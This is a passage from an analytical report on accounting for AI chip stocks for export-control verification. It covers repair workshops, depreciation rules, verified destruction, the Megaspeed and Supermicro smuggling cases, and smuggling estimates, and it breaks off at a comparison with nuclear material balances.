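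Those rates fall within the range of permanent losses estimated from operating logs, but the agreement is weak evidence. Nvidia's figures also cover networking equipment, gaming cards and ordinary returns. The company has sold many more AI chips since October 2025, which would lower both rates. If repairs were cheap, however, the same spending would cover more claims.

Warranty data also cover only a chip's early years. The warranty on an H100 sold in early 2023 with three years of cover expired in early 2026. After that, its owner has less reason to report a fault to Nvidia, just as the chip reaches the age when Titan's GPUs began to fail more often.

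### The Shenzhen workshops

Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so their owners have to go elsewhere. Around a dozen small companies offer repairs, according to two of them in Shenzhen cited by BNN Bloomberg. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before taking on AI chips in late 2024, and by July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month. It can test chips in a room of up to 256 servers, in conditions like those in its customers' data centres. The other rented out GPUs until it switched to repairs in 2025, and can handle up to 200 chips a month. Both mostly repair H100s, but also A100s and other models.

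The workshops test software, diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory, mend fans and replace broken parts. The first charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, and the second charges about 10% of the chip's original price. An H100 cost $22,500 in the 2024 Lenovo sale described earlier. At that price, a $2,800 repair is worth trying if it works more than about one time in eight, even if the workshop charges for failures, so few owners would throw away a dead H100 without attempting a repair.

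An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and the workshops have an interest in exaggerating their success. Still, a business would be unlikely to grow to hundreds of paid repairs a month if the repairs didn't work.

Repair volumes can also give a rough estimate of how many chips are in use. The two firms could together repair 8,400 chips a year. A dozen firms with the same average capacity could repair about 50,000. Industry sources said an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, so 50,000 repairs a year would imply 100,000 to 250,000 chips in use.

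Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary so widely that this figure is consistent with most of them. It could be too high, because the two firms that spoke to reporters may be the largest and may not be working at full capacity, or too low, because newer chips have not yet needed a repair. It also includes A100s that entered China legally before the ban of September 2022. An investigator could make a much better estimate with the workshops' job records, which would list each chip's model and probably its serial number.

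Chips that have been written off can be repaired and used again. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia writes off 1,000 failed chips and sells them to a scrap dealer. The dealer ships them to Shenzhen as scrap electronics, where a workshop revives 500, and the buyers install them at sites that no inspector visits. Malaysia's records match its physical count because the chips have been removed from both, and China's match because the revived chips appear in neither. Material balance accounting therefore misses 500 working chips, even though the data centre's records were accurate.

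If the revived chips go to a declared site instead, the gap turns negative, and an accountant unaware of the repairs may wrongly suspect smuggling.

Reusing parts from failed chips further complicates the accounts. For example, 100 failed units, each a package soldered to a board, might include 60 with a faulty board and 40 with a dead package. A workshop able to move packages could mount 40 of the good ones on the 40 sound boards, producing 40 working chips and leaving 20 good packages. The owner has written off 100 chips, but only 40 packages are dead. Each repaired chip carries the serial number of a board whose original package died.

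### Accounting life and physical life

Most working chips leave a data centre for financial reasons. Companies depreciate a server, meaning they spread its cost over the years they expect to use it. A $30,000 chip depreciated over six years costs $5,000 a year, and after six years the company values it at zero. Shortening the period to five years raises the yearly charge to $6,000 without physically changing the chip.

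The large cloud companies have changed their depreciation schedules for servers several times. Microsoft in 2022 and Alphabet in 2023 extended the useful life of their servers from four years to six. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta extended the life of some of its servers to five and a half. Using these schedules as retirement dates would have moved the affected Amazon chips out of the stock a year sooner and the affected Meta chips six months later, although neither change involved removing a chip.

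Chip makers also record inventory provisions, which lower the value of existing stock that they doubt they can sell. Nvidia recorded $3.2 billion of these provisions in the six months to July 2025, a period in which the US government blocked sales of its H20 to China. Nvidia sold some H20s outside China, so marked-down chips could still end up in servers.

Chips can stay in use much longer than their accounting life. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said at a Cisco conference on 3 February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. He added that its A100s were completely sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), a news item written by a software agent. If that is right, a rule that retires chips after four years would have removed from the count every A100 Amazon installed before February 2022, while customers were still paying to use them.

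Goedecke reports that Google has said it has eight-year-old TPUs in production at "100% utilization". This shows that some chips can last eight years under heavy use. The statement would still be true if only a tenth of the original batch remained, so it gives no survival rate. An accountant could use it to reject a maximum life of three or four years, but not to estimate the average life.

A chip reaches its economic limit, which falls between its accounting and physical limits, when it still works but is no longer worth its electricity and space. Goedecke gives rough figures for Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. On those figures, a data centre with enough power for 10,000 A100s could instead run 5,000 B100s and do 2.5 times as much work. If the owner cannot get more electricity, replacing the A100s makes sense even though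 they all work. Oak Ridge replaced its Titan supercomputer with Summit for a similar reason, though Titan could have kept running.

Universities or small cloud companies with spare power might well want those 10,000 A100s. Sales within the same country don't change the national balance, but they replace one large, well-documented holder with many small ones.

Under the 16 H100e exemption in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an owner could legally sell the chips of a 1,024-chip H100 cluster to 64 unconnected buyers with no entry in the register for any of them. The draft bans splitting a cluster to evade the rules and calls on governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and spot new clusters. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every sale above one H100e but decided against it, partly because they expected few loose chips to remain after governments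 had catalogued the clusters. This expectation is plausible while nearly all chips are in large data centres, but would become less so if cloud companies sold hundreds of thousands of old chips at once.

### A four-year rule and a seven-year rule

An analyst without disposal records, such as one building a national balance from Epoch AI's Nvidia sales data, might assume that chips are retired at a fixed age. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years, which is one reason those data begin in 2022.

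Suppose a country buys 40,000 chips at the start of one year, then 130,000, 340,000 and 490,000 at the start of the next three, for a total of one million. These purchases grow roughly in line with Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal years 2023 to 2026, assuming the last quarter of fiscal 2026 matched the average of the other three. One accountant retires every chip after four years and another after seven, and neither deducts failures.

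The table compares two scenarios. In the first, production freezes and the country buys nothing after year 4. In the second, its purchases double every year, to 980,000 chips in year 5, 1.96 million in year 6 and 3.92 million in year 7. Doubling is close to recent growth. Nvidia reported that data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier. The table gives stocks in thousands of chips, after year-end retirements.

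| End of year | Stock after freeze, 7-year rule | Stock after freeze, 4-year rule | Difference | Share of 7-year stock, freeze | Share of 7-year stock, growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 960 | 40 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 17% | 9% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 490 | 510 | 51% | 13% |
| 7 | 960 | 0 | 960 | 100% | 12% |

The two accountants agree until the end of year 4, when the first chips reach the shorter limit. They then differ by only 40,000 chips, because the country bought so few in year 1. If it had bought 250,000 every year, they would differ by 250,000.

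The number of disputed chips is the same whether purchases keep doubling or freeze, because it depends only on purchases in the first four years. If purchases keep doubling, disputed chips make up only about an eighth of the stock because new ones are still being added. After a freeze, no new chips are added, and within three years every chip in the country is disputed.

At the end of year 6 after a freeze, the four-year and seven-year rules differ by 510,000 chips, about eight times the invented country's sigma of 63,000. If owners had scrapped their chips after four years and kept no records, an accountant using the seven-year rule would report more than half a million missing chips in an honest country. If every chip was still in its rack, an accountant using the four-year rule would find 510,000 more chips than the books contained, and a government could remove that many without producing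 a positive gap.

Real owners would not retire a whole year's purchases on one day, so the difference would grow more smoothly than in the table. After a freeze, owners who could not buy replacements would also have a strong reason to repair old chips and keep them running. Goedecke expects companies short of money to run H100s and even A100s for six years or longer. A retirement age measured during a boom would therefore be too low after a freeze, when more of the estimated stock would depend on it.

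The safest rule is not to write off chips because of their age. The accountant should subtract only chips with evidence of export, irreparable failure, scrapping or destruction, and show separately how many of the remaining chips are old. This will overstate the stock wherever owners scrap chips without reporting it, but the accountant can ask those owners for proof, which isn't possible for disposals that were only assumed.

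### Verified destruction

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would count dead chips as working until their destruction is certified. It would also ban unsupervised destruction, so an owner could not shred a chip first and report it afterwards. An international body would approve the destruction methods, oversee the work and receive a certificate. Article V also prohibits salvaging or reselling components without permission.

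Inspectors have to identify a chip before it is destroyed. The number on the board is not proof of which chip it holds, and a dead chip's ID may not be readable electronically, so inspectors might have to open the package and compare the markings on the die with the factory's records.

Inspectors would need to link each die to its original record, because checking that a chip is a real accelerator would not expose a swap. Suppose a government secretly imports 1,000 dead H100s from foreign scrap dealers, gives them the serial numbers of 1,000 working chips and presents them for destruction. Inspectors would see genuine H100s being shredded. The government could then move the working chips to a secret site, and the books and the physical count would still match because both would fall by 1,000.

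The chip must also be complete, because an owner could remove the high-bandwidth memory, which may still work when the processor is dead, and hand over the rest. Since memory has at times limited China's output of AI chips, the memory stacks could be worth far more than the metal. Inspectors could count the stacks by X-raying the packages or opening them.

Inspectors with enough staff could open every chip, or they could examine a sample if the numbers were large. If 200 of 20,000 chips were dummies, opening about 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same formula the IAEA uses for other items. This kind of testing is unusually cheap here because the owner intends to destroy the chips anyway.

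After that check, the chip has to stay in the inspectors' sight or under their seal until it is destroyed, so that nobody can swap it for another. The certificate should list each chip's serial number, the destruction method, the date and the witnesses. The accountant then enters the chip under verified destruction, cancels any earlier entry that wrote it off as failed or scrapped, and marks its serial number as closed. If that number turns up again in a data centre, inspectors know that either the certificate or the label is false.

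One arms control precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Each side declared the number, types and locations of its missiles, and the other checked the declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. Baker knows of no major failure of this verification system. However, the treaty let each side remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying a missile, so it did not eliminate the warheads. A chip treaty that let owners keep the memory would have a similar loophole, which would be worse if the owner was short of memory.

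Destroying missiles under inspection was much easier than destroying chips would be, because a few thousand large objects can go to a handful of sites where foreign inspectors watch each one being cut up or burned. At the invented country's rate, 60,000 chips would fail each year, or more than 160 a day, in data centres all over the country. Owners would need to store failed chips securely and have them collected regularly. Inspectors could stay in a few places if the chips were taken to elimination facilities, as in Baker's scheme.

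Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, to keep them away from repair workshops. The government's offer would have to compete with what workshops would pay. If a working H100 is worth $22,500, each repair attempt costs $2,800 and half of all attempts succeed, a broken one is worth about $8,450 to a repairer. Buying 60,000 a year at that price would cost about $500 million. A ban on private sales would lower the market price, because buyers would want compensation for the risk, but some owners might then hide their broken chips.

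A buyback would also attract chips that had never been recorded. If the government refused to pay for them, their owners would go back to the workshops, so paying without asking where a chip came from would bring in more of them. The accountant could add each unrecorded chip to the ledger on arrival and subtract it after its destruction. The total added would be the minimum number of chips that the opening stock or the import records had missed.

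## Investigations and court cases of missing chips

Owners do not seek destruction certificates for chips they divert, so most public knowledge of diversion comes from journalists, police and prosecutors. These investigators occasionally collect enough records to draw up a material balance for a single company. The best-documented example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia within three years.

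### The Megaspeed balance

Bloomberg published the main figures on Megaspeed in December 2025. According to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites several times in 2025 and catalogued servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs", according to Bloomberg's report, as quoted by Epoch AI.

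Megaspeed was a new company, so its opening stock was zero. Without any published exports or failures, the balance is:

Book stock = 0 + 136,000 = 136,000

Balance gap = 136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips, or 37% of the book stock

With an alarm threshold of 1.645 sigma, a gap of 50,000 chips triggers an alarm if sigma is below about 30,000 chips, or 22% of the imports. The estimate for Malaysia's national imports in early 2025 had an error of 23%. An error that large would put this gap just under the threshold. Import records for a single company should be more accurate, because analysts can look at individual shipments. If the error is 10%, the gap is 3.7 sigma.

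Errors in the records are therefore an unlikely explanation on their own, but several innocent ones remain.

Some chips may have arrived after the count, because the customs data run to November 2025 and Nvidia saw the largest site that autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports $787 million of imports after Nvidia says it cut the company off. That is about 23,000 chips at Megaspeed's average of $33,800 each. Even if all of them came too late for the count, 27,000 would still be missing. The number missing is probably higher, because some of the 23,000 likely arrived in time to be counted, and any that came after November are not among the 136,000.

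**Storage.** More than half of the imports were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them in the data centres, according to *黃仁勳身旁神祕女子是誰？*, from the Taiwanese news site 自由財經. Nvidia officials said they had also visited separate warehouses and found that the chips there had not gone to China. They would not say whether the stock matched the imports. The missing 50,000 chips would be worth about $1.7 billion and fill about 700 racks of 72, which together would weigh more than 1,000 tonnes. A company might well hold that much stock if its suppliers delivered faster than builders could finish its data centres, though the delay would be expensive.

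If the chips were running somewhere Nvidia did not visit, 50,000 of them would need about 74 megawatts, based on the 1,470 watts per chip that Epoch AI calculated for CoreWeave in 2024. One site of that size would be hard to overlook, but several smaller ones would be easier to miss.

Nvidia has sometimes counted each Blackwell package as two chips. If the 136,000 total includes Blackwells counted this way, only about 102,000 packages were imported and the gap is only 16,000. The declared value makes this less likely. At the prices given earlier, $22,500 for an H100 and about $46,000 for each Blackwell in a rack, 68,000 of each would cost about $4.7 billion, close to the recorded $4.6 billion. With half as many Blackwells, the total would be $3.1 billion. This check is rough because the H100 price excludes the rest of the server.

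The catalogue also covered only hardware that Megaspeed owned. Servers that it had imported and then sold to another company in the same building would be missing from the count but still in the country.

At 9% a year, the highest attrition rate considered, about 12,000 of the 136,000 chips would have failed. At 3%, about 4,000 would have failed. Both estimates assume that all the chips were in service for the whole year, which they were not.

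Late arrivals and a 3% failure rate could account for 27,000 chips. If none were diverted, the other 23,000, or about 320 racks, would have to be in warehouses, at unvisited sites or recorded under another owner. That is possible, so the gap justifies a full count but does not prove diversion.

Accounting for each model separately reveals a further discrepancy. If half of the imports were Blackwells, Megaspeed imported at most 68,000 older chips. If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued included only 5,000 Blackwells, the other 81,000 were older chips, at least 13,000 more than the customs data show. Either the 86,000 also includes Blackwells in the warehouses, or the customs data missed some older chips. In the second case, at least 63,000 Blackwells would be missing, and the surplus of older chips would hide part of that shortfall in the combined total.

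### What the companies and governments say

Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers and says it complies with US export controls. Thairath reports that Nvidia said its inspections had accounted for all the chips on site and found no evidence of diversion. Bloomberg also found no clear evidence that chips had gone to China. Nvidia's statement does not resolve the gap, because inspectors can account for every chip on a site's own list without checking whether the list matches the imports.

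The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US officials and Singaporean police inspected the company on site that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, and by 16 November 2026 it had disclosed no charges.

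The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List on 23 November, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to sell them controlled American goods, which officials will refuse by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The listing is based on a risk of diversion, which requires less proof than a court case.

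Megaspeed has pointed to inspections by American and Malaysian authorities as evidence in its favour. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry rejected this, saying that its visits were routine and that it had never cleared the company. The ministry is now working with customs officers to determine whether any of the chips left Malaysia. Their findings would supply the export figure missing from the material balance. Malaysia has required permits for such exports only since July 2025, so permit records cannot cover earlier exports. Singapore is investigating whether servers that it recorded as going to Malaysia went elsewhere.

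On 12 November, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that the company did not say how many chips it owns or which models they are. To be useful, the census would have to list serial numbers and explain what happened to any chip in the import records that is not found, including those sold or sent for repair.

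The recount will also have to deal with hardware that has moved. In April 2026 Bain Capital's data-centre business, which had hosted Megaspeed's largest site, cut ties with the company. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) left open what would happen to the servers Nvidia had seen there.

Head Topics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts* reports that internal records reviewed by Reuters list $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025, nearly three times the recorded imports. Contracts, like export licences, can far exceed deliveries, so the records are less helpful than this total suggests. One entry is a $1.52 billion order by a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, for 440 Blackwell systems. At $3.45 million each, these are probably 72-chip racks, which would total about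 31,700 chips. But the contract was for computing power in overseas data centres, and the records do not show any hardware reaching China.

The strongest physical evidence of Blackwells in China related to this case is a single rack. A Chinese company offered it as collateral for a loan, and the bank's filing included its serial number, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The story connects a Shanghai data centre to Megaspeed's former chief executive. Reporters entered the serial number in a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Gigabyte would not say who bought the rack. Its sales record could show whether the rack was ever in Megaspeed's book stock, but one rack is only 72 chips, about 0.14% of the gap.

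### The Supermicro indictment

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege both a diversion and an attempt to deceive the people doing the counting. iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* reports that they have charged co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, outside contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and a manager in the company's Taiwan office. Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, is not a defendant.

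Prosecutors say that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to the buyer through Taiwan. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the buyer accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue in those years. Supermicro's sales figures could therefore be accurate even though the stated destination was false.

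The indictment gives a value for only part of the alleged shipments to China, about $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025, but it says that "most" of the servers went there. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips. At that rate, the $510 million would be about 16,000 chips and half of the servers about 40,000. Epoch AI assumes in its model that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion were diverted.

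Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, and Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that the Taiwan manager has not appeared in court and that the judge will sentence Sun on 8 September 2027. Supermicro said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but no court has yet decided how many servers reached China.

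### When the counted chips are not chips

According to the indictment, the buyer's sites contained thousands of non-working replica servers for Supermicro's compliance staff to inspect. UA.News reports that some of the replicas had serial numbers attached. Such replicas can falsify the counted stock, which the balance treats as its most reliable term.

The earlier formula for the gap assumed that inspectors might miss chips but would never count something that was not there. If they also count F false items, the formula becomes:

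Gap = H + G − N − F

H is the number of chips that inspectors miss, G is the number of book entries for chips that are gone, and N is the number of chips missing from the books. If somebody secretly ships 4,000 chips abroad and replaces them with 4,000 replicas, G and F both rise by 4,000 and the gap does not change. If the replicas carry copies of the original serial numbers, checking labels against the site's register will not reveal the swap either, because every listed number is still on a label in the building.

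Inspectors can expose replica servers by testing a small random sample, while looking at the label on every server might find none. Suppose a site lists 5,000 servers and 1,000 are replicas. By the IAEA's sampling formula, switching on 15 servers chosen at random and reading their chips' electronic identifiers gives a 95% chance of including at least one replica.

Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes cases in which companies removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, so a count that was correct at the time would soon have been wrong. Inspectors who visit sites one after another could also count the same servers twice if the owner moved them between visits. They can guard against both problems by comparing serial numbers across sites and returning without notice.

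This matters for counts like the one at Megaspeed, although Epoch AI says Megaspeed appears to be a different company from Supermicro's unnamed buyer. Unless inspectors tested the machines, a count is evidence only of how many objects that look like servers the owner could show them. Fake servers in the count can only make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Estimating sales in the Chinese market

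Investigations cover only the cases somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, researchers have either counted sellers of restricted chips inside China, where selling them is legal, or scaled up the known cases of diversion.

The think tank CNAS used the first method for its estimate for 2024:

Smuggled chips = number of vendors × average chips per vendor

Epoch AI reuses these inputs and gives a 90% range of 38 to 150 vendors and a 95% range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year per vendor. If both distributions are lognormal, their medians are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips. Their product has a median of about 118,000 chips a year and a 90% range of roughly 19,000 to 740,000. These are close to CNAS's published median of about 140,000 and the range of 17,000 to 772,000 that Epoch AI takes from CNAS's model.

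About 86% of the variance (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the number of chips per vendor. Journalists have good evidence that dozens of vendors exist. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 in 2024 and contacted 25, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 and spoke to 11. Their sales volumes are much harder to establish. One vendor said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The sales ledgers of ten typical vendors would narrow the range a great deal, whereas finding more vendors would barely change it.

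The method also depends on whether vendors' sales vary independently. CNAS drew one average for the whole market, which makes any error in it systematic. Drawing each vendor's sales separately would make the range far too narrow. Epoch AI instead treated some variation as common to the whole market and some as specific to each vendor.

Less reporting was available on the number of vendors in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range to 20–200. It also raised the upper limit on sales per vendor for April to July, when the United States restricted sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that one vendor sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and raised its total to cover the rest. Its resale estimate through the end of 2025 is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

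### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI's second estimate starts from a list of alleged diversions that adds up to about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for about 111,000, so these two cases make up 89% of the list. The others include an estimated 10,000 chips for Aperia, a company that Singapore has charged. Tom's Hardware reports that new charges in the Aperia case in November covered 917 servers in 41 transactions, or about 7,300 chips if each server held eight.

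The calculation then discounts weak allegations and divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light:

Total diverted = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI assumes that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China. Using the midpoints of the ranges for Megaspeed and Supermicro reduces the total for the listed cases to about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for the accuracy of reports is 80%, which lowers that figure to 153,000. If 24.5% of smuggled chips are detected, the total including undetected chips is about 620,000 H100e, not far from Epoch AI's median of 530,000.

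Epoch AI's report gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text has 10–80% with a median of 25%, while a note has 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the range in the note, because a lognormal distribution with a 90% range of 10–60% has a median of 24.5% (the square root of 0.1 × 0.6), while a range of 10–80% would give about 28%. In the rough calculation above, a detection rate of 10% gives 1.5 million H100e, 60% gives 255,000 and 80% gives 191,000. The discrepancy therefore affects the low end of the estimate much more than the middle.

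No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI was influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and argues that investigators who catch a repeat offender also uncover the earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but a single rate implies that a $2.5 billion scheme and a suitcase of chips are equally likely to be detected. If investigators detect 80% of the volume in very large schemes and 10% of the rest, the same list gives an estimate of about 400,000 H100e instead of 620,000.

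Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies the effect of any false allegation. Epoch AI attributes about 55,000 H100e to Megaspeed before scaling, which becomes about 180,000 of the total with these midpoints. If the company's census found every missing chip in a warehouse, the estimate would fall by nearly a third.

Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that smugglers brought more than 300,000 H100e into China. The case list alone does not justify that confidence. If only the $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China and none of Megaspeed's chips did, the list's total would fall to about 59,000 H100e. The claim relies on a low detection rate and on vendor evidence.

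### Blending the estimates

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer, so counting diverted chips and counting chips that reach buyers should give the same total. Epoch AI averages random draws from both estimates, with more weight on diversion because indictments include specific quantities. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power.

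The blended median is closer to the resale figure of 700,000 than to the diversion figure of 530,000, even though diversion has more weight. This is because the draws are averaged and both distributions have a long upper tail, so a very high draw from either one raises the average more than a very low draw lowers it.

Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors are independent. Epoch AI does not state the weights, but a 60–40 split between two independent lognormal distributions gives a median of about 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.5 million, which is close to the published result. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the same weights would give a median of about 600,000 and a range of 200,000 to 1.9 million.

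The truth probably lies between these cases. The largest uncertainty in each estimate comes from a different guess, the detection rate in one and sales per vendor in the other. But the estimates share some evidence, since five of the smaller cases, about 9,000 H100e in total, are on both the diversion list and the resale list. The overlap may be much larger, because the *Financial Times* found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale between April and July 2025, with Supermicro's servers prominent among them, and the $510 million of servers in the indictment left for China during the same months.

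Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports a similar case, in which Chinese tax invoices show that Sharetronic sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers for $92 million. The invoices would be evidence of resale for one method. Some of the servers may already be in the other method's Supermicro total, but only serial numbers could show how many.

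Other published estimates provide little independent support. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and projected it into 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's vendor model. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI reports them:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
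| Chips smuggled in 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e through 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's range for 2025 is much narrower than the CNAS range it started from, and that narrowing is hard to justify for a projection. The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes smugglers carried newer models. About half of the chips in its 2025 estimate are Blackwells, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. An accountant who needs a ledger for each model should start from the chip counts and treat the mix of models as a separate source of error.

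Evidence from buyers could eventually provide a better check. Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. Some of these companies may never have obtained the chips. But satellite images and power connections could show how many of the sites are running, and errors in that evidence would not depend on what vendors told reporters or which smugglers the police caught.

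## Past reconciliations in other fields and what their gaps turned out to be

Megaspeed's census may eventually explain its missing chips, but nobody has yet publicly traced a large gap in chip records to its cause. Nuclear accountants and weapons inspectors have had much longer to explain their gaps, and four of their cases are documented well enough to compare: the American plutonium stockpile, the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, South Africa's enriched uranium and Iraq's banned weapons. Most of the gaps had innocent causes, but a gap in Iraq's account of its bacterial growth medium, a laboratory supply that hospitals also buy, exposed a secret weapons programme.

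### Plutonium in the United States

In 1996 the US government published a balance of all the plutonium it had made or acquired since 1944. Its accountants worked from paper records that began in the early 1940s and from electronic data that the nuclear sites had reported since the late 1960s. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) brought the figures up to date. In tonnes:

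| | To September 1994 | To September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Used in wartime and nuclear tests | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | −3.4 | −7.8 |
| Decay, fission and transfers | −2.4 | −2.8 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Book stock | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| Counted stock | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Gap | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The 1994 gap was 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5% of all the plutonium acquired. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the missing amount would be enough for about 350.

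The U.S. Department of Energy's 1996 report describes how the department and its contractors handled differences between recorded and measured plutonium. They investigated each difference as a possible theft, checked for security breaches, and could shut down an operation until they had an answer. The report attributes the differences to plutonium stuck in equipment, materials that were hard to measure, poorly measured waste, spills, and recording and rounding errors. It does not give the number of kilograms due to each cause.

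The department, which was judging its own record, gave two reasons for thinking that theft did not cause the gap. About 68% of the gap arose before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were cruder, which fits measurement error well. The sites that handled the most plutonium also had the largest gaps, but this is weaker evidence because a busy plant also gives a thief more plutonium to take and a wider margin of error to hide the theft.

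Better evidence came when crews emptied and closed old buildings. They recovered 0.3 tonnes at Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs, and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford, a production site in Washington State. This plutonium had never left the sites, and finding it cut the gap from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes.

Of the remaining 2.4 tonnes, 1.1 belong to Hanford and 0.9 to Rocky Flats. Most of the Rocky Flats share probably went to Idaho as waste. The plant had recorded 332 kilograms of plutonium in its waste from 1954 to 1970, but a joint study by the two sites in 1995 put the amount at 1,101 kilograms. The records up to 1966 were the worst. They showed about 115 kilograms, roughly a seventh of the revised figure for those years, because the plant had no good way to measure the plutonium in waste containers. For 1967 and 1968, however, the revised figures are lower than the originals.

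The department had not entered this correction in the balance by 2009. Doing so would reduce the gap to about 1.6 tonnes.

Estimates of the plutonium in waste differ by more than the gap they are supposed to explain. The department's separate estimate of all plutonium in waste was 9.7 tonnes, 1.9 more than the discards in the balance. Counting all of it would shrink the gap to 0.5 tonnes, but some of the waste came from outside the government's programme. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary estimate of 12.7 tonnes, which would turn the gap into a surplus of 2.5 tonnes. Either that estimate is too high or the reactors made more plutonium than the records show.

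Understated waste is still the most likely explanation for most of the gap. But a theft of 8 kilograms would have added only 0.3% to the gap, and no revision of the waste figures could rule that out. Outsiders also cannot check the whole balance because the 1996 report left out plutonium sent abroad under military agreements and any losses by the armed forces, which were classified.

Before 1978, the accountants called the gap "material unaccounted for" and sometimes included ordinary operating losses in it. The department therefore had to restate most of the old figures before adding them up.

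### The leak at Thorp

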